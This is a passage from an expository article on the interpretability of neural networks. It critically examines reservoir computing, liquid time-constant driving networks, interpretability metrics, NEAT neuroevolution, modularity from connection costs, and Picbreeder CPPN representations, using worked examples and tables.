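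| Neuron | Pulse at step 1 | Pulse at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 0.854 | 1.4 |
| r₂ = x₁ − x₂ | −0.604 | −0.4 |
| r₃ = 2x₁ + x₂ | 0.979 | 1.9 |

The readout still needs x₁, which it can compute as ½r₁ + ½r₂, as r₃ − r₁, or as −¼r₁ + ¼r₂ + ½r₃. All three give the same output for every input, but the weight on r₁ is ½ in the first, −1 in the second and −¼ in the third. Neither the size nor the sign of that weight shows what r₁ contributes to the decision.

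With 135 neurons that each mix the same two traces, the weights have to satisfy only two equations, which leaves 133 of them free. Real liquid neurons are nonlinear and not exact mixtures of each other, so some weights usually do fit the training data better than others, but the reason may be unrelated to what a neuron represents. If one neuron carries the signal plus some noise and another carries only the same noise, the best readout subtracts the second from the first, which gives the second a weight of −1 even though it contains no information about the signal.

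In the pattern test, a readout neuron's output stayed almost constant while the activity of the liquid fluctuated strongly. Maass and colleagues examined the readout's weights and found them spread over many neurons, not concentrated on a few unusually steady ones. They concluded that each readout learns to treat a large set of different liquid states as equivalent. These sets exist "purely from the perspective of the readout elements", so no part of the liquid represents "pattern zero". This is an extreme form of distributed representation, which the designers welcomed.

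### Attempts to understand reservoirs

Herbert Jaeger had independently developed the echo state network, a similar machine with non-spiking units. Researchers later grouped both under the name reservoir computing, according to Zhang and Vargas (2023) in *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and Its Interdisciplinary Applications*. The field shrank to a niche during the deep learning boom after 2010 and then revived, partly because a reservoir can be an optical device or another physical system instead of a computer program.

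Critics object that nobody has a reliable way to analyse a working liquid and find out what it computes. Researchers in the field say similar things. Han, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *Interpreting reservoir computing through the equivalent visualization of its loss landscape*, write that the "black-box nature" of reservoir computing makes its predictions less interpretable. To address this, they draw its loss landscape, a map of how the error changes with the parameters. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, distinguish explaining the operations inside a model from explaining the overall function it computes. A loss landscape explains neither, but it helps show why some reservoirs are easier to train than others.

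Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues get much further in *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing* (2025) by choosing reservoirs whose workings they can calculate. In the simplest version, each input symbol has a random code of +1s and −1s. At each step, the reservoir shifts every number in its state by one place, moving the last to the front, and adds the new symbol's code.

For example, let A's code be (1, 1, −1, −1) and B's code be (1, −1, 1, −1). After A arrives, the state is A's code. When B arrives, the state shifts to (−1, 1, 1, −1), and adding B's code gives (0, 0, 2, −2). To find the latest symbol, the readout multiplies the state by each code, place by place, and adds up the products. A scores 0 and B scores 4, so the latest symbol was B. To find the previous symbol, the readout first undoes one shift, which gives (0, 2, −2, 0). Now A scores 4 and B scores −4, so the previous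 symbol was A.

Here the readout needs no training, and every weight can be explained as part of a symbol's code, moved back by a known number of steps. Older symbols remain in the state as a kind of noise. The theory estimates how often the right symbol still gets the highest score, and its predictions matched experiments on 30 variants of echo state network, including nonlinear ones with trained readouts. The experiments tested memory for sequences of symbols. They do not cover spiking liquids or explain what a reservoir does when it classifies speech.

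Another approach is to design units that mean something by themselves. Monzani and Prati list nanoscale oscillators among the systems that people have used as reservoirs. A damped oscillator obeys

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω²x = u,

where ω sets its natural frequency and γ how quickly it stops. With weak damping it responds mainly to rhythms in the input near its own frequency. If a designer chooses a different frequency for each oscillator, the weight on a five-hertz oscillator shows roughly how much the output depends on rhythms near five hertz. This works best when the oscillators do not interact. Strong connections between them bring back the mixing that made the random liquid unreadable.

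Next-generation reservoir computing, which Daniel Gauthier and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes the random circuit altogether. It stores the last few inputs and calculates products of them, and a linear readout combines the results. With the current input and the previous one, the terms up to second degree are a constant, u(t), u(t−1), u(t)², u(t)u(t−1) and u(t−1)². If the inputs are 0 or 1, the formula

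y = u(t) + u(t−1) − 2u(t)u(t−1)

computes the XOR of the last two inputs. Each weight belongs to a term that a person can look at and name.

This method fits the 2002 theorem exactly, since delays have the separation property and polynomials have the approximation property. Maass and colleagues had mentioned storing recent inputs in a delay line as the obvious choice for engineers, but objected that the nonlinear pattern recognisers people attached to it could get stuck in poor solutions during training. Polynomial terms avoid this because the trained part is still linear.

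The number of terms grows quickly with the number of stored values. Ten stored values give 55 products of two and 220 products of three, and 100 stored values give 5,050 and 171,700. The weights can also become ambiguous again. In a smooth signal, u(t) and u(t−1) are almost equal, so raising one weight and lowering the other hardly changes the output. The method therefore gives the most readable results for small systems with few variables, as in some physics problems.

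Most current work on spiking liquids has other goals. In *Reservoir Computing*, Liu, Azmine and colleagues (2026) compared echo state networks with liquid state machines at predicting a chaotic time series. The echo state networks made smaller errors with small reservoirs, but the liquid state machines scaled better and were more robust to low-precision arithmetic, which matters for energy-saving hardware. In *Heterogeneity-enhanced stochastic resonance improves liquid-state computing in delayed spiking neural networks*, Nath and Yamakou (2026) found that a moderate amount of noise and some kinds of variation in connection strength reduced the prediction errors of a 50-neuron liquid. Both groups judge a liquid by how well it predicts, much as its inventors did.

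### Liquid networks that are trained

Gradient descent trains all the connections in a liquid time-constant network, whereas a liquid state machine has a fixed reservoir. The names are similar, but "liquid" in "liquid time-constant" refers to how fast a neuron reacts, which changes with the input.

Their equation comes from a standard model of chemical synapses. For a neuron with state x that receives signals yⱼ from other neurons,

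ẋ = g(e − x) + Σⱼ gⱼ S(aⱼyⱼ + bⱼ)(eⱼ − x).

The first term is a leak, which pulls x towards a resting value e with strength g. Each synapse also pulls x towards its own value eⱼ, with a strength of at most gⱼ. The S-shaped function S, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of gⱼ that is active, depending on the sending neuron.

For example, a neuron might have g = 1, e = 0 and one synapse with gⱼ = 4 and eⱼ = 1. When the synapse is closed, ẋ = −x, and x falls towards 0 with a time constant of 1. When it is fully open, ẋ = −x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 5x, and x approaches 0.8 with a time constant of 1/5. The input makes the same neuron react five times as fast. In an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network (CT-RNN), the time constant does not depend on the input.

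Unlike the liquid state machine, these networks were meant to be interpretable. Each parameter has a biological meaning, such as the strength of a synapse. But knowing that meaning alone is not enough to understand what a trained neuron represents, just as it is not enough to know that a number is a weight.

### Nineteen neurons that steer a car

The best-known result is a system for keeping a car in its lane. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) arranged liquid time-constant neurons in a sparse pattern inspired by the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A neural circuit policy has four layers. Sensory neurons pass the input to interneurons, which feed recurrently connected command neurons, and these drive a motor neuron that sets the steering. The driving network had 19 control neurons, connected by 253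 synapses to one another and to 32 input features.

Those features come from a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over the camera image. According to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), the team trained both parts at the same time on many hours of video of people driving around Boston, together with recordings of the drivers' steering. They then tested the system on a real car.

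According to Synced (2020), the small network matched recorded human steering about as well as much larger ones, and its control part was 970 times sparser than that of a network built from LSTM units (a common type of recurrent unit with gates that control its memory). Error on the recordings was a poor guide to driving. The LSTM network had the lowest error, but it failed to drive properly when Lechner and colleagues let the networks drive and added noise to the camera images.

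To examine interpretability, they plotted each neuron's output and time constant at every point along the road. They compared how 13 neurons of the new network and 64 LSTM cells varied with the steering output. They also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels with the most influence. Hasani said that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and IST Austria's announcement said that people need not regard the system as a complex black box.

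That description fits the 19 neurons better than the whole system. The complete network had about 75,000 trainable parameters, and a 19-neuron control network of the same kind in a later study had 1,833. Nearly everything the car learned about roads is therefore in the convolutional part, an ordinary opaque network. Someone who establishes that a command neuron turns the wheel left whenever feature 7 is high still needs to know what feature 7 represents. Unlike the joint angles in Thrun's rules, these 32 features have no names. The saliency maps help somewhat, but they are post-hoc explanations of the part that was not designed to be interpretable.

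### Measuring whether the neurons are readable

Several later studies quantified the claim. They are useful but not independent, since each shares at least one author with the 2020 paper.

In *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effects of the wiring and the neurons. They trained liquid time-constant (LTC) networks and ordinary CT-RNNs, each with sparse four-layer wiring and with all-to-all wiring, and tested them in a driving simulator built from real recordings. Their main measure of interpretability was the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the curvature of the road, averaged over all neurons. A score of 1 means a perfect correlation, whether positive or negative, and 0 means none. The last column gives the share of 125 runs in which the car left the road in summer scenes with heavy noise.

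| Network | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter | Crashes with heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTC, sparse, 19 neurons | 0.66 | 0.64 | 11% |
| LTC, all-to-all, 19 neurons | 0.66 | 0.70 | 18% |
| CT-RNN, sparse, 19 neurons | 0.65 | 0.63 | 20% |
| CT-RNN, sparse, 64 neurons | 0.57 | 0.52 | 5% |
| CT-RNN, all-to-all, 64 neurons | 0.40 | 0.32 | 68% |

Sparse wiring made a clear difference for the 64-neuron CT-RNNs but almost none for the LTC networks, whose all-to-all version scored slightly higher in winter. So sparse wiring cannot fully explain why the activity of the 2020 network's neurons followed the road.

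Farsang and Grosu (2026), in *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, then studied only densely connected networks, all with 19 neurons. They added a second input-dependent control on how fast each neuron reacts. The two versions of this model both had correlations of about 0.65 in summer, and 0.69 and 0.77 in winter. One of the seven other models did about as well, with 0.67 in summer and 0.66 in winter. The other six, which included standard designs such as LSTM, ranged from 0.32 to 0.53. They concluded that densely connected networks can also behave interpretably.

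The simpler models have fewer parameters per neuron, so for a fair comparison one might give them more neurons. Farsang and Grosu unexpectedly found that this made the models less interpretable by the same measures. They think this is because each neuron in a small network has to be useful. The drop from 0.65 to 0.57 in summer between the sparse CT-RNNs with 19 and 64 neurons is consistent with this explanation. Small size may therefore account for much of the interpretability that people have credited to biological wiring.

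But the correlation is a doubtful measure of interpretability. Farsang and Grosu calculate it between each neuron and the policy's final output, reasoning that the output follows the road. If all 19 neurons copied the steering command, the network would get a perfect score, and a person would learn nothing about how it chose that command.

The XOR networks from the beginning show that the measure can even rate the less readable design higher. Over the four possible inputs, OR and AND each have an absolute correlation of 0.58 with the output, while the recoded units g1 and g2 each reach 0.90. In the readable network, the two units do different jobs, and neither closely matches the output.

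The robustness measure has a similar weakness. Both studies compare saliency maps made with and without noise in the image and count a network as better if its maps change less, so a map that always highlighted the same patch of sky would get a perfect score. The maps also describe only the convolutional part of the network. They can differ between networks because that part learns together with the 19 neurons, but they do not show what those neurons do with the features they receive.

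Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, tried to find out what single neurons respond to. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the true state of the robot, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. Each path through the tree is a condition in words, such as "the angle is small and the speed is high". This is a little like running TREPAN on each neuron separately, except that the tests refer to the robot's physical state rather than the network's inputs.

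They then calculated three scores. The first is how much a neuron's activity varies while the same condition holds (less is better). The second is how much more the most informative neuron reveals about a condition than the next-best one, and the third is how far each neuron responds to only one condition. The scores often disagreed. On the pendulum and similar tasks, the LSTM networks did best on the first score but clearly worse than plain feedforward networks on the second. Only the second score went together with shorter explanations, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.51, compared with −0.15 to 0.16 for the other two. Whether one design counts as more interpretable than another can therefore depend on which score researchers choose.

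None of these scores tests whether a person can predict what the car or robot will do if someone switches off a neuron. That test would take fairly little effort on a network with only 19 neurons.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) argues that explaining a network in parts requires finding groups of connections that do something meaningful by themselves, and that all-to-all wiring gives no hint of where one group ends and another begins. A small dense network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and therefore 2³³⁶, or about 10¹⁰¹, possible groups. In a sparse network, the missing connections suggest where to look. This argument is compatible with the result for densely connected networks, because a neuron's activity can follow the road closely even if nobody can separate the part of the network that makes it do so. The all-to-all LTC network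 that scored as well as the sparse one had 1,577 synapses against 444, so tracing a steering decision through it would mean checking more than three times as many.

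## NEAT: networks whose wiring is evolved, from 2002

The driving experiments suggest that small networks can be easier to follow than large ones, but a designer seldom knows in advance how small a network can be. NEAT starts with no hidden units and adds units and connections over many generations of artificial evolution. In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen presented it in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* as a more efficient way to search for good networks. They wanted to keep networks small throughout the search, not only at the end, because fewer connections mean fewer weights to search over. The resulting networks may also be easier to understand, but that was not the aim.

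### Breeding networks

In neuroevolution, a program scores every network in a population on a task, and this score is the network's fitness. The better networks produce the next generation through mutation (random changes) and crossover (combining two parents). The method needs no gradients, so it suits tasks where the only feedback is an overall score, such as how long a robot stays upright.

Crossover is difficult because many different networks can compute the same function. One parent might have hidden units A, B and C, and the other the same units in the order C, B, A. The two networks behave identically, but a child that takes its first unit from the second parent and the rest from the first has C, B, C and lacks A. Ten hidden units can appear in 3,628,800 orders. Parents with different wiring are even harder to combine, and some researchers had given up on crossover.

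### Genes and growth

A NEAT genome lists a network's units (node genes) and its connections (connection genes). Each connection gene records the sending unit, the receiving unit, the weight, whether the connection is on, and an innovation number. In the first generation every input connects directly to every output, and the networks differ only in their random weights.

Most mutations change weights, but two kinds change the topology. The add-connection mutation links two unconnected units with a random weight. The add-node mutation puts a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. For example, if unit 2 connects to unit 4 with a weight of −0.5, the mutation switches that connection off and inserts unit 5. The connection from 2 to 5 gets a weight of 1, and the one from 5 to 4 gets the old weight of −0.5.

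Stanley and Miikkulainen chose these weights to disturb the network as little as possible. However, their activation function, 1/(1 + e^(−4.9x)), turns an input of 1 into 0.99 and an input of 0 into 0.5. When unit 2 is at 0, unit 4 now receives −0.25 instead of 0. New structure therefore often makes a network worse at first, and improves it only after some generations of weight changes.

### Crossover by innovation number

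Every new connection gene gets the next number from a counter shared by the whole population, and offspring inherit it unchanged. If the same structural mutation happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. Genes with the same number therefore have the same origin and connect the same two units, although their weights may differ. To combine two parents, the program only has to line up the numbers:

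| Innovation number | 1 to 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | present | – | – | present | – | – |
| Parent 2 | present | present | present | – | present | present |
| Type | matching | disjoint | disjoint | disjoint | excess | excess |

Disjoint genes are unmatched genes within the range of the other parent's numbers, and excess genes lie beyond it. The child takes each matching gene from either parent at random and all unmatched genes from the fitter parent. If parent 2 is fitter, the child has genes 1 to 8, 10 and 11. If the parents are equally fit, the child inherits the unmatched genes at random too.

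Innovation numbers match units by their place in the wiring, not by what they compute. In one XOR network, the hidden unit may detect that both inputs are on, while in another with the same wiring it detects that both are off. A child that takes the hidden unit's weights from one network and the output unit's weights from the other will fail at XOR.

### Species and shared fitness

New structure would soon die out if it had to compete with networks whose weights were already well tuned. NEAT therefore sorts the population into species of similar networks, which compete mainly among themselves. It measures the distance between two genomes as

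δ = c1·E/N + c2·D/N + c3·W

E is the number of excess genes, D is the number of disjoint genes, N is the number of genes in the larger genome, and W is the average weight difference between matching genes. The constants c1, c2 and c3 set how much each term counts. In most of the experiments, c1 and c2 were 1 and c3 was 0.4.

For the two parents in the table, E = 2, D = 3 and N = 10. If W = 0.5, then δ = 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7. But Stanley and Miikkulainen also allow N = 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20 genes, and then δ = 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2. Two networks count as the same species when δ is below a threshold, usually 3, so these two would be in the same species with N = 10 but not with N = 1.

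If N is the size of the larger genome, unmatched genes add at most 2 to δ, because the two genomes have at most 2N genes between them. So with a threshold of 3, differences in wiring alone could never put two networks in different species. Stanley and Miikkulainen say that an average weight difference of 3.0 matters about as much as one unmatched gene. That is true only if N = 1, when the weight difference adds 1.2 to δ and the unmatched gene adds 1.

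To stop one species from taking over, NEAT divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, so each species gets offspring in proportion to its average fitness. Suppose a population of 150 contains an old species of 120 networks with an average fitness of 10 and a new one of 30 with an average of 8. The old species gets about 83 offspring and the new one about 67. Without this division, they would get 125 and 25.

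### Exclusive-or and pole balancing

Stanley and Miikkulainen first tested whether NEAT could grow hidden units when a task requires them. NEAT solved XOR in all 100 runs, taking an average of 32 generations and 4,755 network evaluations. The solutions averaged 2.35 hidden units and 7.48 active connections.

The main test was to balance two poles of different lengths, hinged to a cart that the network pushes along a track. In the easier version, the network receives the positions and velocities of the cart and poles. In the harder one, it receives only the positions and has to work out the velocities from past inputs. The table gives the average number of networks each method evaluated before finding a solution.

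| Method | With velocities | Without velocities |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary programming | 307,200 | – |
| Conventional neuroevolution | 80,000 | – |
| SANE | 12,600 | – |
| Cellular Encoding | – | 840,000 |
| Enforced Subpopulations (ESP) | 3,800 | 169,466 |
| NEAT | 3,600 | 33,184 |

ESP, the strongest competitor, evolves only the weights of a network with fixed wiring. It was not significantly slower than NEAT on the easier version of the pole-balancing task. On the harder version NEAT was five times as fast, mainly because ESP got stuck and had to restart about four times per solution. If the restarts are left out, the two methods searched at similar rates. No method had a significant advantage when the final networks had to balance the poles from 625 new starting positions.

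In ablation experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen removed parts of NEAT and repeated the easier task.

| Version | Evaluations | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| No growth (10 hidden units from the start) | 30,239 | 80% |
| No species | 25,600 | 25% |
| Random starting networks | 23,033 | 5% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |

The averages leave out failed runs, so they understate how badly the version without growth did. New structure could not survive without species, so the version without them also had to start from random networks, and its result reflects both changes. Crossover, which the innovation numbers were designed to make possible, mattered least.

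### Controllers that people have explained

NEAT's pole-balancing networks were small. When given velocities as inputs, they had between zero and four hidden units, while the fixed networks had ten. One solution to the harder version, without velocities, has a single hidden unit, and Stanley and Miikkulainen could explain what it does. The unit tracks the difference between the two pole angles, and a connection from the unit to itself carries a trace of earlier values. Comparing the current difference with this trace shows whether the poles are moving apart or together, so the network does not need to calculate each pole's velocity separately.

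This is a good explanation of an evolved network because it refers to physical quantities and gives the self-connection a purpose. It also predicts that without that connection, the unit could no longer tell whether the poles are moving apart or moving together. Stanley and Miikkulainen did not report testing this.

Stanley and Miikkulainen explained a larger controller by tracing its history through several hundred generations of one species. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004), pairs of simulated robots collect food for energy and try to collide with each other, and the one with more energy wins.

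| Generation | Change in the network | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | No hidden units yet | Follows its opponent even when it has less energy |
| 200 | Stronger inhibition from the energy sensor | Rests when low on energy, so the opponent wastes its own |
| 267 | New hidden unit 22 | Can switch to an all-out attack and collects more food in between |
| 315 | New hidden unit 172, between a sensor and unit 22 | Times its attacks much better |

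A researcher can look up when each unit appeared and compare the robot's behaviour before and after. But other weights may also have changed in the 67 generations between the second and third rows, so unit 22 may not have produced the attack alone. Deleting unit 22 from the later network would be a more direct test.

This approach gets harder as networks grow, and in the robot duels growth helped. Over 500 generations, the leading networks went from zero hidden units to almost six on average, and their number of connections tripled. The best network had 11 hidden units and 202 connections. Stanley and Miikkulainen described it only in general terms, noting, for example, that its recurrent connections let it take past events into account.

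They also evolved networks with fixed wiring and scored the best ones by how far up the rankings from the NEAT runs they could win. Networks with five hidden units and 144 connections scored 80.3% on average, compared with 91.4% for NEAT's champions. Larger fixed networks, with ten hidden units and 263 connections, scored only 40.4%. NEAT therefore found better strategies than a search that began with large networks, but people could no longer take in its best network at a glance.

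### Structure that nobody needs

NEAT found the smallest possible network, which has a single hidden unit, in only 22 of the 100 XOR runs. The other 78 networks had at least one hidden unit that the task does not require, and a person would have to understand that unit too.

One reason is that the original NEAT can only add structure, as Hadjiivanov and Blair (2016) point out in *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution*. A later version of NEAT added a phase that removes units, but they considered this ad hoc because it begins only when the population's average complexity reaches a preset level. Their own system can delete units at any time and sorts networks into species by the number of hidden units.

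Stanley and Miikkulainen chose the winners of robot duels at random to check whether networks grow even when growth is useless. The population still contained very simple networks, but its largest networks became larger than the champions of the real duels. Stanley and Miikkulainen concluded that the champions had grown because growth helped them. That is a fair conclusion about the champions' overall size, but it does not show that every unit in them was useful. NEAT can also accumulate a lot of structure with no benefit, as the largest networks in the random runs show.

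Some useless parts are easy to find. *PropNEAT* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2024) shows an evolved network in which one unit receives nothing from the inputs and another sends nothing to the output. A program can detect both by following the connections forwards from the inputs and backwards from the output. It is harder to find a unit that is connected to both the inputs and the output but whose effect another unit cancels.

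### Fewer parameters, but many layers

PropNEAT evolves the topology as NEAT does but trains the weights by gradient descent. On one dataset, the original NEAT reached an AUC of 0.614 after almost 24 hours, while PropNEAT reached 0.888 in about an hour and a half. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Merry and colleagues compared PropNEAT with other methods on 58 binary classification datasets. Its networks had a mean AUC of 0.842, against 0.811 for dense neural networks, but the two methods' rankings did not differ significantly. The evolved networks had 176 parameters on average. The dense networks had hidden layers of 256, 512, 512 and 256 units, and therefore more than 524,000 weights between the hidden layers alone.

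This is a large difference in size, but Merry and colleagues used the same large dense network for every dataset, so the comparison does not show how small an ordinary network could have been. Logistic regression, which has one weight per input, had a mean AUC of 0.832 and did not rank significantly worse than PropNEAT either. It did much worse on some datasets, but it is a far simpler model to read where it does well.

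The evolved networks were also deep for their size, with about 12 layers on average, and a typical connection skipped two or three of them. All 176 numbers would fit on one page, but tracing a prediction would still mean following many steps that feed into one another in an irregular order. Merry and colleagues say only that the networks are "potentially more explainable" and that analysing their structure may reveal clearer relationships. Their experiments measured accuracy, size and training time.

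### Networks as formulas

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a software library in *TensorNEAT* that runs NEAT on graphics processors, up to 500 times as fast as a widely used older version. The library can also export a network as mathematical formulas or Python code, which they say makes networks easier to interpret.

The XOR networks show when this helps. If step(z) is 1 when z is above 0 and 0 otherwise, one network with a single hidden unit is

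h = step(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

y = step(x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5)

and another is

h = step(0.5 − x₁ − x₂)

y = step(1.5 − x₁ − x₂ − 2h)

Both networks compute XOR and have the same wiring diagram, but their formulas show that h means "both" in the first and "neither" in the second.

But any neural network, including a large language model, can be written as formulas, and exporting it this way doesn't change what it computes. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues allowed networks of up to 50 units and 100 connections. A network of that size becomes a long chain of formulas with up to 100 weights, and most of its intermediate quantities have no name. The researchers measured speed and fitness, but not whether the formulas help people predict what a network will do.

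Named inputs can do more than evolved wiring to make a network interpretable. In *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026), Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz used NEAT and PPO, a standard gradient-based reinforcement learning method, to train controllers that decide when, where and how much delivery vans should charge. In simulations of 20 cities, the best NEAT controllers completed 96.8% of shifts on time and the best PPO controllers 98.6%. Vales-Alonso and Alcaraz call the learned policies interpretable because they depend on only a handful of signals, such as how urgently a van needs to charge and how busy the stations are, a reason that applies equally to both methods.

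### A cost on connections

Stanley and Miikkulainen considered lowering the fitness of large networks, but decided against it because nobody knows how large the penalty should be for a given task. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, avoided choosing a fixed penalty by using an algorithm that optimizes for high performance and low connection cost as separate goals. They wanted to know why so many biological networks are modular, meaning they consist of densely connected groups with few connections between them.

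They did not use NEAT. Their networks had a fixed set of units in layers, and evolution could add or remove connections and change weights and thresholds. The input was an eight-pixel "retina", and the network had to detect whether both the left and right halves contained an object. Certain patterns of four pixels counted as objects. The task therefore splits naturally into a question about the left half, a question about the right half, and an AND.

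In one condition, evolution selected only for performance. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Because performance mattered more, the algorithm took the cost into account only 25% of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000.

Clune and colleagues measured modularity with a score called Q, which compares the number of connections within groups in a network with the number expected by chance. The groups are chosen to make Q as high as possible. Splitting a network into two equal halves with no connections between them gives a Q of 0.5.

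| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One unit that answers the left question and one that answers the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 3 for the networks with a cost, 65 for those without | |

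The last row comes from a follow-up in which Clune and colleagues took perfect networks from both conditions and changed the task so that an object on either side was enough. The question about each half stayed the same, and only the way of combining the answers changed. The networks evolved with a connection cost needed far fewer generations to adapt, which suggests that they answered the two questions separately.

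Clune and colleagues write that this modularity makes evolved networks "easier to understand", but they did not test this with readers. Their results partly support the claim. In 39% of the runs with a cost, one unit answers the left question and another the right, so a person can name both units. But the left and right inputs were in separate modules in 56% of those runs, so at least 17% had separate modules without a pair of units that gave the two answers. In those networks a person knows where to look for the left answer but still has to work out how several units encode it. These units may be like g1 and g2 in the recoded XOR network.

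A high modularity score (Q) does not prove that a network's modules correspond to parts of the task. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that does not divide into parts, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were black. The connection cost increased modularity on this task too, though not to the level reached on the divisible task. Someone who assumed that each module in such a network handled a separate part of the task would be wrong.

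Modularity therefore best helps a person understand a network when the task has separable parts and someone has checked that the modules match them. The person can then consider less of the network at once. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* that penalizing connections also leads to hierarchy, in which modules combine into larger ones. Hierarchy could help in the same way, but they studied performance and the speed of adaptation, not how well people understood the networks.

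### Small genomes, large networks

NEAT needs a gene for every connection, which makes it impractical for very large networks. HyperNEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and colleagues introduced in 2009, avoids this with an indirect encoding. It gives every unit a position in space and uses NEAT to evolve a small network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network), which takes the positions of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Two layers of 100 by 100 units have 100 million possible connections between them, and one small CPPN can set them all. As *TRON* (2026) explains, the same function generates all the connections, so patterns recur across the network and a small genome can produce a large architecture. A person may be able to read the CPPN and learn, for example, that nearby units excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other. But the large network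 produces the answers, and a person can't tell what its units respond to from the rule for its wiring. The regularity can also be a handicap. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) cites studies in which HyperNEAT did poorly on some large problems, such as Atari games, and struggled when similar situations required very different actions.

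## Evolved and trained networks that draw the same picture, from 2007

In HyperNEAT, a CPPN sets the weights of a larger network. CPPNs, which Kenneth Stanley had introduced two years earlier, in 2007, can also be used more simply to draw pictures. A network that draws is unusually easy to inspect because its whole output, and the output of each hidden unit, can be shown as an image. Researchers could therefore take a skull image that people had evolved on a website, train a second network to draw the same skull, and look at how each network builds up the picture.

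### How a small network draws

A CPPN draws an image one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it receives the horizontal position x and vertical position y, both between −1 and 1, the scaled distance from the centre, d = 1.4√(x² + y²), and a constant 1. Its three outputs give the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each CPPN draws only one image, unlike generative models that draw whatever a user asks for.

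Since positions are the only inputs, the image is a complete record of the network's behaviour. Colouring each pixel according to a hidden unit's output there also shows how that unit responds to every possible input. With a language model, researchers have to infer a unit's behaviour from a sample of inputs.

The units in a CPPN use different activation functions, including sine, cosine, an S-shaped curve and a bell-shaped Gaussian, and evolution picks one for each unit. These functions make some regularities easy to produce. The Gaussian in the networks discussed here is 2e^(−x²) − 1, which has the same value for x and −x, so a unit that applies it to the horizontal position produces a pattern whose left half mirrors its right half. Later units that depend on the horizontal position only through this unit also produce symmetric patterns. A sine applied to the horizontal position produces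 stripes.

### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder was a website where people bred CPPN images. It showed a visitor 15 images, the visitor picked one or more, and a version of NEAT mutated and combined the networks behind those images to make the next 15. This version didn't divide the networks into species, because people's different tastes already kept the population varied. Visitors could publish an image, and others could continue breeding from it. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), the site ran from 2008 to about 2016, and the surviving records cover 9,758 published images and their ancestors.

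The vast majority of CPPNs draw meaningless blobs, but visitors found some that draw skulls, butterflies, apples and cars, mostly without setting out to find them. One car, for example, descends from a frog, which descends from an eye, which descends from a face.

In 2011, Brian Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder images as fixed targets and ran NEAT to search for them without human guidance. Earle and colleagues describe the outcome as a failure, and Kumar and colleagues report that the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals.

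In 2018, Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune studied the Picbreeder networks with weight sweeps, which change one weight step by step while a person watches the image. Kumar and colleagues summarise the study as finding that many of the networks had separate controls for features people would want to vary separately. In an image of an apple, for example, one weight might change the size of the fruit and another the angle of its stem.

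### Unified or fractured

Kumar and colleagues coined the term "unified factored representation" for this kind of organisation, which represents each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart. They called its opposite a "fractured entangled representation", which splits one regularity into several pieces that interfere with unrelated regularities.

To see the difference, suppose two networks each draw a pair of eyes at positions −1 and 1 on a strip of five pixels. One computes each pixel's distance from the middle, |x|, and lights up the pixels where this distance is 1. The other adds the outputs of two units, A and B.

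| Position x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance \|x\| | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lit where \|x\| = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lit where \|x\| = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5A + B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both networks draw the same eyes, but they respond differently to a change. In the first, raising the required distance from 1 to 2 moves both eyes outwards together. In the second, raising the weight on A from 1 to 1.5 brightens only the left eye. This shows the fracture, since each eye has its own unit. The change also shows the entanglement, since it makes a grey spot appear in the middle, where A and B no longer cancel each other.

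A factored network is not necessarily the most compact one. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of one skull might have no separate control for the jaw, since the jaw never moves in a single picture.

### One skull, two networks

The evolved skull network has irregular wiring, with many connections that skip layers. Kumar and colleagues first gave this wiring random weights and trained it to draw the skull. All three attempts got stuck in poor solutions.

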